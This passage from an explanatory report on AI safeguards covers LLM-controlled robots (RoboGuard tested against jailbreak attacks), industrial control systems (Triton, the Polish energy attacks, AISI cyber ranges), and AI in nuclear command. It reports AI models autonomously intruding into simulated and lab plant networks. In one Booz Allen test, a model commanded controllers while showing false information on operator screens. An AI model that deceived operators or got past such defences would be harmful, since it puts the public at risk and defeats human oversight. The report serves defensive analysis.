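4. Conventional software translates the robot's proposed plan into the same language and checks it, one action after another. A plan that satisfies every constraint goes ahead. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with one that does.

Suppose the map shows a person and a doorway. The model might write these two constraints, where G means "always", F means "eventually" and ¬ means "not":

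G(¬goto(person)): never drive to the person.

G(goto(doorway) → F(¬goto(doorway))): after driving to the doorway, move away again.

A plan fails if it breaks any constraint in the safety specification. Ravichandran and colleagues want the plan that replaces it to preserve as much of the user's request as safety allows, but their published algorithm either accepts the whole original plan or uses the safety specification alone.

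The most important design choice is to keep the user's words away from the model that writes the constraints, so that a manipulative instruction can't directly influence those constraints. The last step mathematically guarantees that the final plan will satisfy the constraints, but this makes the plan only as safe as the constraints are. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and adding more randomness to its answers raised it to 25.7%.

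The team tested 70 harmful prompts in each of three kinds of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per type of attack. They also tested 35 harmful prompts on a real wheeled robot.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, strongest attack prepared without access to RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Simulation, attacker able to see RoboGuard's internal state | Not measured | 5.2% |
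| Real robot | 100% | 0% |

RoboGuard cut unsafe behaviour about fortyfold in the first test and failed about 1 time in 19 in the hardest one. It blocked none of the safe tasks. On the real robot it had no failures in 35 trials, but a sample that small is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8%.

RoboGuard adds less protection if it fails in the same situations as the other layers. In the tests, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, both planned the robot's actions and wrote RoboGuard's constraints, so a hazard it failed to recognize could get past both the planner and RoboGuard. The planner and RoboGuard also relied on the same map. In one trial, someone told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had nothing to forbid and let the robot explore. It blocked the plan once the robot had detected a person. If the sensors had mistaken the person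 for furniture, RoboGuard would have had no basis for blocking the plan.

Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard depends on an accurate map. They also say that models that directly control a robot's movements need their own guardrails. RoboGuard checks named actions such as "go to the doorway", whereas the models in Grover's experiment chose positions for the arm's joints. Ravichandran and colleagues also leave for later work the problem of teams of robots that exchange information.

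### More checkpoints, and more false stops

A review led by the University of Pennsylvania argues that preset limits are no longer enough for robots that work in unpredictable places. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the review recommends writing explicit rules for the AI, adding safety checks at several stages, and training models on data that shows when an action is dangerous. All three are recommended because an action's safety depends on context. Pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but the same movement is harmful if someone's hand is in the way.

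Rules and training data both act on the model that controls the robot, so they probably share many of its weaknesses. Checks at other stages are more likely to be independent. However, the RoboGuard paper shares all five of its authors with the review, so the review's support for such checks is hardly independent evidence.

Every added check can also stop a robot that is doing nothing wrong. Experiments on four AI models in 2026 found that false safety warnings could halt robots. Defences that relied only on instructions to the model helped it ignore false warnings but also affected its response to real ones. Some models no longer stopped completely, but instead got stuck acknowledging the warnings or raised false alarms.

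Even a small rate of false alarms matters if most instructions are harmless. Suppose one household instruction in 1,000 is hazardous and a check wrongly stops 1% of the others. The owner would see about ten needless stops for each justified one and might well turn the check off. Grover's check raised no false alarms in 15 harmless trials, but that is too few trials to rule out a rate of up to 20%. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if a robot is lifting a patient or standing in an emergency exit.

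Another safeguard is for an uncertain robot to ask a person. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that a robot that asks too often can overwhelm its operators and slow the work, and that a robot may be confident in a dangerous situation. Automatic checks avoid the delay, but if the robot does many kinds of work, they must be able to recognize what is unsafe in all of them. A simple limit on force works without that ability, which is a good reason to keep it even when a more sophisticated check is available.

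### When would harm by robots be catastrophic?

Unlike a pathogen, a robot has to get to each victim separately. Its battery runs down, and people can leave, close a door or switch it off. The harm therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of robots, unless they carry something much more destructive than a mechanical arm.

There is good evidence that the same AI can control very different machines. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of machines including a robot arm, a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* counts more than $18.7 billion raised by companies that build AI models for robots, and estimates that dedicated funding for the safety of these models "rounds to zero". The post announced a new organisation working on that problem, so its authors had a reason to stress the gap.

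There seems to be no documented case of robots controlled by language models causing mass casualties. The fear that they could is conjecture, based mainly on the fact that robots can share software. If many robots run the same model or receive the same remote update, one mistake or one intruder could affect all of them at once (a common-cause failure).

Suppose a company has 100,000 household robots, and a bad update gives each one a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring somebody before the company can withdraw the update. We would expect 100 serious injuries, more than the 50 in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Unrelated faults could injure just as many people over several years, but the company would have time to notice the pattern. Each robot in the same fleet would need to kill ten people on average to reach the million deaths in the expert survey's definition.

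Sending an update to a small group of robots first is an easy safeguard against this. In a trial on 1,000 robots, the expected number of injuries would have been one before the company decided whether to continue. Limits on force and speed that remote software cannot change would help even if the company noticed nothing. The Machinery Regulation also requires a new assessment after a substantial physical or digital modification that affects safety, according to iTeh Standards' summary. It may be hard to decide when a change to a language model on a distant server counts as a substantial modification.

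Limited strength offers less protection when a robot is armed. Armed forces already use remotely operated drones that can kill. The idea that AI would direct large numbers of them against people without authorisation is still speculative, and getting from there to human extinction would require further assumptions. ISO 10218 excludes military and police robots, and a limit on force makes little sense for a machine built to injure. The remaining safeguards are control over who can obtain such machines, human approval before they attack, and a reliable way to call them off. The machines also depend on people for ammunition, repairs, and fuel or electricity, and those people could refuse to provide them.

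## What stops a cyber intrusion from becoming an infrastructure disaster?

In a robot, a language model may be only a step or two from the motors. A power station or waterworks has more barriers between an outsider and the machinery. The operational technology that runs the equipment usually has its own network, separate from the office network. Engineers developed the protections behind that boundary mainly to cope with broken equipment and human mistakes, long before they had to think about hackers. Most of these protections work the same way whether the intruder is a person using AI or an AI agent acting without authorisation.

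| Layer | What it does | Does it depend on software? |
|---|---|---|
| Network separation | Lets only necessary traffic pass between office and plant | Yes |
| Access control | Checks who is logging in and what they may change | Yes |
| Controller protection | Prevents changes to the program that runs a machine | Partly, since some controllers have a physical key |
| Operators | Notice a problem and correct it | Partly, since they rely on screens and alarms |
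| Safety instrumented system | Brings the process to a safe state when it exceeds a limit | Usually, but on separate equipment |
| Mechanical protection | Relieves pressure or stops a machine by physical means | No |
| Manual operation | Keeps a service running by hand | No |
| Spare capacity | Replaces what a damaged site no longer supplies | Mostly no |
| Restoration | Repairs the equipment and restarts the service | Partly, since staff need clean backups |

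### From a break-in to physical damage

An intruder who takes over a company's office computers can immediately steal documents or lock out the staff. Causing physical damage takes much more work, because the intruder has to reach the controllers, find out which of perhaps hundreds of devices matter, and understand how the process will respond to a change. Even then, the plant's other protections may stop the process before anything breaks.

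An intruder who makes a control system keep heating a pressurized vessel of liquid can burst it only if three safeguards fail. First, a high-pressure alarm should prompt an operator to shut off the fuel. If nobody does, the safety instrumented system closes a fuel valve at a preset pressure. If that fails too, the pressure pushes open a spring-loaded relief valve, which has no computer or network connection.

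Most of these layers protect people by shutting down the plant. That prevents an explosion but causes an outage, which may be all the attacker wanted. The last three layers in the table determine whether an outage becomes a disaster. Grid operators keep generating capacity in reserve so that they can lose a large power station without a blackout. They also ensure that some stations can start without outside electricity and then help restart the others.

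The two groups of layers are connected, because a service returns much faster if its equipment is intact. Utilities hold few spare large transformers, and a new one can take years to arrive. A safety system that shuts a site down quickly may therefore keep a blackout to hours instead of months.

### Why the safety system must be separate

A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, its own controller and its own valves or switches. It rarely has to act. Industrial safety standards grade these systems by their probability of failure on demand. Systems in the lowest of the four grades may fail up to one in ten times when needed, while those in the third grade fail less than once in 1,000 times.

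As in any layer of protection analysis, those figures are valid only if the safety system is independent of the controls it guards. If one controller did both jobs, a single fault could cause the danger and disable the response to it.

Sharing a controller is even more dangerous when there is an intruder, because someone who can reprogram it can create the hazard and disable the protection at the same time. The grades don't measure this risk, because they cover faults in equipment and design rather than deliberate sabotage.

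IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in the process industries, calls for enough independence that problems in the ordinary controls do not compromise the safety function. Companies have reasons to compromise on this separation, because it means paying for duplicate sensors and cabling, and operators find it convenient to see everything on one screen. A link that only sends data out of the safety system provides most of that convenience at less risk. The computers that engineers use to program the safety system also have to be separated, because attackers can use them to reach it, as they did at a Saudi company in 2017.

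### Triton

In 2017 intruders got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The security company FireEye disclosed the attack that December and named the malware Triton, after the plant's Triconex controllers, which Schneider Electric makes.

Network separation failed, and the intruders got from the company's office network to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety system. Access control did not stop them there. The safety system's controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

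Detection failed as well. When the plant shut down unexpectedly in June, the people who examined it blamed an ordinary fault. The intruders stayed in the network until a second shutdown, in August, led to a proper investigation.

The safeguard that worked was the controllers' fail-safe design. Each controller runs its program on three processors and checks that they agree. In August a check found a mismatch, so the safety system shut the plant down as designed, and nobody was hurt.

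The intruders seem to have triggered the shutdown by accident, so the incident is only weak evidence that the same check would stop a more careful attempt. Disabling a safety system does not cause an explosion unless something also pushes the process into danger. But FireEye believed that the intruders had a foothold in the ordinary control system too. It pointed out that an attacker who controlled both systems would be limited only by the plant's physical and mechanical safeguards, which might have meant just relief valves and similar devices.

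### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at energy sites across Poland. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by one of the country's national cybersecurity teams, covers wind and solar farms and a large plant that produces both heat and electricity. The team's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* adds a smaller heat and power plant, which took more than three months to investigate.

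| Site | Layers that failed | Layers that held | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Access control, remote supervision | Local generation | Grid companies lost contact with the farms, which kept generating |
| Large plant heating nearly half a million customers | Access control, early detection | Security software on its computers | The software blocked the destructive malware |
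| Smaller plant heating about 50,000 residents | Network separation, access control, controller protection | Operators, backups | A turbine and a water treatment system stopped briefly, but customers kept their heat |

Access control failed at all three kinds of site. The farms' remote-access systems required a password but no second proof of identity, and many devices still had their default passwords. CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across facilities, so one stolen password may give an attacker access to several of them. This is a common-cause failure that costs little to fix. At some of the farms, the computer that displays the substation's status had a different password, and the attackers failed to damage it.

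The farms kept generating because the turbines and solar panels did not need instructions from the grid company to run. But at two sites the attackers disabled digital relays that detect and isolate electrical faults, and CERT Polska thinks they had enough access to disrupt generation as well. According to its analysis, the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped. Spare capacity would have made up for the lost generation.

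Suspicious activity at the large plant began in March 2025, months before the attack. The plant's security software did stop the final step, a program meant to wipe the company's computers. This is a good result for detection, but it came very late in the pathway.

The smaller plant is the most instructive case because the attack there had a physical effect. The intruders came in through a communications network that the plant shared with other energy sites and that was not set up to keep the sites separate. They failed to log in to the plant's main firewall, but they didn't need to because they were already behind it. They spent a week looking around, then stopped several controllers and locked the staff out of them.

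Operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. CERT Polska credits this quick response with keeping the outage short. The operators began the recovery at about 7:30 in the morning, while the intruders stayed in the network until after ten. The reset also erased records that investigators would have wanted.

As in Saudi Arabia, the staff first took the attack for an ordinary mistake. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, and the company reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew what had happened elsewhere. It concluded that companies should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

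### What AI models do in simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model attacks without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

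In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It could not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the parts that resemble an ordinary office network, so its failure is not evidence that industrial equipment stopped it.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

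Both ranges were easier targets than a defended site. The model started with access to the network, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that experts had built a sequence of weaknesses into the ranges for it to find. Nobody was watching for intruders, the networks lacked common security tools, and a model wasn't penalized for actions that would set off an alert. Completing Cooling Tower shows that a model can get through a simulated control network, but at a real plant an operator or a relief valve might still prevent the damage.

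AISI removed some of these advantages in a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates a well-protected company and has no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

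Zero Energy contained automated protection software, but still had no team responding to alerts. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, and a mistake in the range's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The range also has no industrial equipment, so the result concerns only the outer layers. It is a serious warning about those layers because the models found a route that nobody had designed for them.

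Active defenders can make cyberattacks much less likely to succeed. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI agents that defended several simulated networks. Attacking agents succeeded 41–100% of the time without opposition and 0–55% of the time against the defenders. In one scenario, the defender kept all 15 machines safe. The quality of the monitoring mattered most.

Booz Allen, an American contractor that sells cybersecurity services, tested frontier AI models on real industrial equipment in a laboratory that imitated a factory. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models achieved all eight of the company's objectives, including moving a robotic arm. One run went from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Firewalls and network separation slowed the models or revealed unusual activity, but the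 models often found another way. In one run, a setting on the equipment itself blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely.

This test weakens the idea that specialised knowledge protects a plant, because a single run combined work that had previously taken several specialists and days of effort. The protection that operators provide also looked vulnerable, because a model worked out that it could command the controllers while showing false information on the screens. Staff need some gauges whose readings do not pass through the same computers. However, the test's rules required the models to wait for human approval before any physical action, and a laboratory is much smaller and simpler than most working plants.

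The security company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, including water and power. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best models produced workable plans in 89.5–92.9% of attempts, but Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* puts their rate of complete success at only 17.9–31.9%. The models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, and they did not carry out any of the plans on real equipment.

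In one intrusion, attackers used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water utility's management interface as a possible route to the utility's controls. Help Net Security reports no evidence that the attackers reached them.

Companies that run their own models can refuse requests for help with cyber intrusions and ban the users, but those safeguards may protect infrastructure only for a while. Open-weight models are beyond such controls, and AISI found in July that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills.

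### AI inside the control room

Robert M. Lee, the head of the industrial security company Dragos, writes in the company's *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) that early adopters are also deploying AI directly in operations, where it helps run equipment. He mentions discussions and some early deployments of agents that make decisions at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining.

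Nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published joint advice on this in December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks in a plant, and train the staff who will work with it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task at all, or whether established technology would do.
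3. Set up governance and testing, so that someone is responsible for the system and tries it on test equipment before it touches the live plant.
4. Build in human oversight and fail-safe practices.

In their fail-safe advice under the last principle, the agencies assume that the AI will sometimes fail. Operators should decide in advance how poor its output can get before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They should know how to bypass or replace the AI, and should add the new ways it can fail to their safety procedures and emergency plans. The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Where possible, the plant should send data out to the AI system instead of giving it a permanent connection into the plant's network.

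The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models can invent plausible but false information. CISA distinguishes them from simpler predictive models, which companies already use near the machinery to spot early signs of a fault. Language models usually belong in the business offices, working on data exported from the plant.

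Models have improved since the agencies wrote this, but better accuracy would remove only one of their objections. AI may still respond too slowly for a process that needs action within a fixed time, its reasoning is hard to audit, and it may not meet the strict standards for certifying safety equipment. If the same model also advises the operator and decides when to shut the plant down, one error can defeat both layers of protection.

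The agencies acknowledge that lost skills and false alarms can weaken human oversight here too. They suggest training people to check the AI's output against other sensors or what they see and hear themselves. When AI controls equipment directly, problems can also escalate before an operator notices. The guidance is voluntary, so its effect depends on how many companies follow it.

### Patch faster, or build limits that software cannot change?

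Most cybersecurity agencies give priority to the outer layers and to recovery. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and watch continuously for intruders. It also wants them to be able to isolate and restore a compromised system while critical services continue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre's Peter Haigh acknowledged that this advice was not new but said it had become more urgent.

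The lessons from Poland are similar. CERT Polska wants plant operators to treat shared networks as no more trustworthy than the internet and to monitor traffic between them. The American advisory *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* recommends changing default passwords immediately and requiring suppliers to do the same.

Lee stresses monitoring inside the plant, which he says too many organisations neglect. Without it, they can't tell whether an attack, a fault or a mistake caused a shutdown. His company, Dragos, sells monitoring products, so he has a financial interest in recommending them, but the mistaken first diagnoses in Saudi Arabia and Poland support his view. He also wants companies to remain able to operate without AI, in case a supplier fails or withdraws its product.

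Other engineers start from the physical damage an attack could cause. In cyber-informed engineering, which the US Department of Energy and its Idaho National Laboratory promote, designers identify the worst things a plant could do and change the equipment so that no command can cause them. A waterworks, for example, can install a chemical pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose even at full speed, so an intruder who controls every computer on the site still cannot exceed that limit.

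Supporters of this approach argue that nobody can find every software flaw, and that a plant often can't install a fix without stopping production. Many plants wait for scheduled maintenance, so installing fixes "within hours" is unrealistic for them. Recent AI results strengthen the argument, because if an intruder can reach the control zone in 16 minutes, a safeguard that needs a person to read an alert and make a decision may act too late, while a relief valve opens at the same pressure however fast the attacker is.

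But engineered limits have drawbacks. They are expensive to add to an existing plant, and each one covers a particular hazard that an engineer has to anticipate. Relief valves can also stick if nobody maintains them. The most important drawback is that these limits prevent destruction but don't keep the service running. A relief valve would not have helped the grid companies that lost contact with Polish wind farms.

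The two camps are therefore partly talking about different harms. At a site that holds enough pressure, poison or stored water to kill many people, physical limits should come first because they are the safeguards least likely to share a weakness with the others. Detection, spare equipment and practised recovery matter more where the main danger is a long loss of electricity or water.

Combining the approaches works well because patching and detection make intrusions rarer, while a mechanical device makes each intrusion less likely to cause an accident. Suppose intruders would gain control of a dangerous process once in ten years. Better patching and detection might cut that to once in 20 years, and a mechanical device that fails one time in 100 would then cut accidents to about one in 2,000 years. Patching and detection alone would have to make intrusions 200 times rarer to achieve the same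 result.

### Where the layers are thin

Small water utilities have few of these layers. A handful of people may run the whole system, with no security specialist and a contractor maintaining the controls remotely. These utilities often lack a separate safety system. Over about six months in 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, Help Net Security reported in October. In the same period, an attack shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

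Regulation also offers limited protection. American law requires water utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and prepare emergency plans, but most of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems are smaller. In May 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency announced that more than 70% of the covered systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating the law.

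Simplicity gives water systems some protection. A water tower keeps up the pressure for hours without a computer, and staff can often open valves and start pumps by hand. When intruders disabled a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, the utility switched to manual operation and customers still had water.

A failure at one small utility would also fall far short of most definitions of a catastrophe. The larger danger is that many utilities use the same equipment and contractors, so one weakness could affect hundreds together. AI makes that more plausible by reducing the labour needed to attack each target. Manual operation would then be harder to rely on, because neighbouring utilities that normally lend each other staff and spare parts would all need them at once.

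## What keeps AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons?

Nearly all the safeguards against the use of nuclear weapons have to work before launch, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. It has nothing comparable to a relief valve, which can prevent an explosion even after an operator has made a bad decision. The safeguards that work before launch belong to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and networks that governments use to warn, order and restrain their nuclear forces.

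Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has to meet two conflicting requirements. The weapons must always be ready if the rightful leader orders their use, and they must never go off otherwise. AI could contribute to a launch by a machine or a person without authority, or to a launch that a leader with full authority orders because of a false warning or bad advice.

### From a sensor to a launch

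Governments keep the details secret, and the systems differ between countries. The American one is the best documented. If its sensors reported an attack, the response would go roughly like this:

1. Satellites detect the heat of missile engines soon after launch, and radars on the ground track the missiles later in their flight.
2. Officers at warning centres compare the reports and judge how likely the attack is to be real. Heat sensors and radars work on different physical principles, so the same oddity is unlikely to fool both.
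3. Commanders and advisers confer with the president and describe the responses that planners have prepared.
4. The president decides. No other official has to agree.
5. The president uses a code to prove who is speaking, and the order goes out in a coded form that crews check against codes of their own.
6. At least two people carry out the order together, because neither can launch alone. On many weapons, electronic locks (permissive action links) also prevent arming without the right code.

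Who can authorise nuclear use varies by country. In India, only a political council can do so, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Layer | Protects against unauthorised use? | Protects against a mistaken order? |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of sensor | No | Yes |
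| Assessment by officers | No | Yes |
| Consultation | No | Yes, if there is time |
| Decision reserved for the leader | Yes | Only if the leader doubts the warning |
| Authentication codes | Yes | No |
| Two-person rules | Yes | Rarely |
| Locks on weapons | Yes | No |
| Forces that can survive an attack | No | Yes, because the leader can afford to wait |
| Crisis hotlines | No | Yes |

A code proves that the president gave the order but can't show whether the order was justified. The launch crews can't see the warning data, and they are trained to carry out a valid order quickly. So if the president believes a false warning and orders a launch, the codes, locks and two-person rules won't stop it, even if they all work as designed.

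AI's ability to find software flaws might help an intruder reach a command network, but a launch would still need valid codes and physical actions by several people. It is probably more likely that a government would mistake the intrusion for an attack. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, American and Chinese experts warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible. A leader could then order a launch in response to an act that neither government had authorised.

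The people who operate the safeguards are vulnerable too. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Their paper, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, warns that an adversary could use personal data and AI to identify nuclear staff and to distract or deceive many of them at once. Governments screen these staff for judgement and loyalty, but on the assumption that an adversary's actions do not affect their weaknesses. A two-person rule gives less protection if the same campaign is influencing both people.

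### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Oko satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. By his later account, he doubted that an American first strike would consist of only five missiles. He also knew the system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He reported the alarm as a malfunction. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

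A person stopped an error made by a partly automated system, which is the purpose of human control. Su and colleagues use the incident to illustrate the danger of relying on immature or poorly tested warning systems.

However, one success is weak evidence of how often such a layer fails, because it is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. American officers also caught two well-known false alarms, one in 1979, when a training scenario appeared on warning screens as a real attack, and one in 1980, caused by a faulty computer chip. Three successes out of three are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The sample is also biased, because if a false alarm had led to nuclear war, there might be few people left to study it.

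If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors and the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide what to do, so nobody knows whether his report would have led to war. Two of his reasons for doubt might not be available to an officer working with modern AI. A better system's mistakes could look more plausible than a five-missile attack, and the officer would have less reason to distrust a system that had performed well for years.

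### What governments have promised

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control, but none of the promises is a treaty.

| Date | Who | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, the UK and the US | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| September 2024 | States at a summit on military AI, including France, Pakistan, the UK and the US | Human control and involvement in nuclear decisions |
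| November 2024 | The US and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly, by 118 votes to 9 | NC3 systems, including those that use AI |

The 2022 promise covers actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". That includes warning and intelligence, which inform those decisions. The November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could hand its whole warning system to AI and still comply, as long as a person gave the order.

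Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position by October 2025, according to Su and colleagues. But the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical" because the technology had not been fully studied. His statement leaves open what Russia will do once it has studied AI further.

American law is less definite than the 2022 promise. In 2023 members of Congress introduced a bill to bar federal funding for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but it did not pass. The defence authorisation act of December 2024 instead contains a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban on funding. Under that policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision.

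The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is the broadest of these texts. As quoted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), it demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons no longer exist. But RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state either voted against the resolution or abstained. The United Nations reported that France, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed it in committee, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the United States did too. France and the United States had already made their own promises of human control, so they probably opposed the resolution more because they dislike outside rules than because they want to automate.

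In 2026 the promise nearly became part of a much wider agreement, at the conference that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) hold about every five years to review the treaty. Sethi and Samudra (2026) write that proposals for human control of NC3 at first had unusually broad support there. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed this language in earlier drafts, and that the final draft left it out. The delegates then failed to agree on any document, for the third conference in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. A main reason was a dispute over Iran (Arms Control Today, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*), so the passage on AI would probably have been lost even if Russia had accepted it.

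Later meetings produced general statements. After Donald Trump met Xi in September, the Chinese government affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", and the American government announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. These arrangements include no enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date and made no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). In December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear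 nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

Some countries without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control because they fear that promising it makes human decisions to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. Su and colleagues report that these countries' doubts led to the removal of a sentence on human control from a 2023 declaration on military AI, for which the United States was seeking other countries' support.

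### Is a person in the loop enough?

Shaw and colleagues began from a concern that keeping a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient". Those who make this argument all want to keep the human, but they say that an approval at the end of the process does little good if something has already gone wrong earlier.

A leader cannot personally inspect the satellites and has to rely on reports from people and machines. Su and colleagues, drawing partly on work by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, identify strategic warning, targeting and decision support as areas where states use AI or may come to use it. AI could be involved in all three without the power to launch and still determine what the leader believes. Shaw and colleagues list "good decisions based on bad information" as one of the risks.

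The quality of a briefing written by a language model could also mislead a leader. A polished, detailed report normally suggests that experienced staff have thought about what it says. An interviewee told Shaw and colleagues that a president might assume they had, even if a model had produced the report almost instantly. The president might never have faced such a decision before, even in an exercise.

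Automation bias is especially hard to prevent in nuclear warning. Su and colleagues fear that operators will come to mistake a machine's suggestions for their own judgement. In most jobs, people learn when to distrust a tool by seeing it make mistakes. Operators of nuclear warning systems get very little of this experience because real alarms are rare and nobody has ever seen a correct warning of a large nuclear attack.

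Leaders also have little time to decide on a response. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and detection, assessment and consultation use up part of that. Neighbours can have far less time. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at targets in Pakistan, including an air base near its nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said his country had 30–45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A person can formally approve a response in that time but can hardly check the evidence for it.

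Some of the pressure to use nuclear weapons comes from AI outside nuclear command, control and communications. If AI helps one country find another's submarines or mobile missile launchers, the other may fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack. It may then adopt a policy of launching on warning, firing its own missiles before the incoming ones land. Su and colleagues cite concerns about the safety of American submarines in a 2024 report from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and similar concerns about mobile launchers in Chinese research. In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian drones with AI guidance damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. A promise to keep a person in control of nuclear launches does not restrict any of these systems.

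Governments also disagree about what human control means. For conventional weapons, the United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of a human in the loop, and Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss degrees of human involvement. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who wrote Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* with the American researcher Melanie Sisson, wants the United States and China to agree on a definition. Otherwise they could use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

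Human approval is still useful despite these convincing objections, because it prevents a software fault from directly starting a nuclear war. It is also fairly easy to keep, whereas a state that has automated the decision may be reluctant to restore human approval if it thinks its rivals are faster.

### The case for AI in nuclear warning

Many of the specialists whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed thought that AI could make warnings more reliable. It can combine data from more sensors than people can follow and recognise patterns they would miss. Fewer false alarms would reduce the opportunities for a fatal mistake. Su and colleagues acknowledge that faster analysis could also leave leaders more time to think.

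The size of the benefit depends on how rare real attacks are. In an invented example, a real attack occurs on one day in a million, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The system will produce about 1,000 false alarms for every correct one. The table compares this arrangement with three others.

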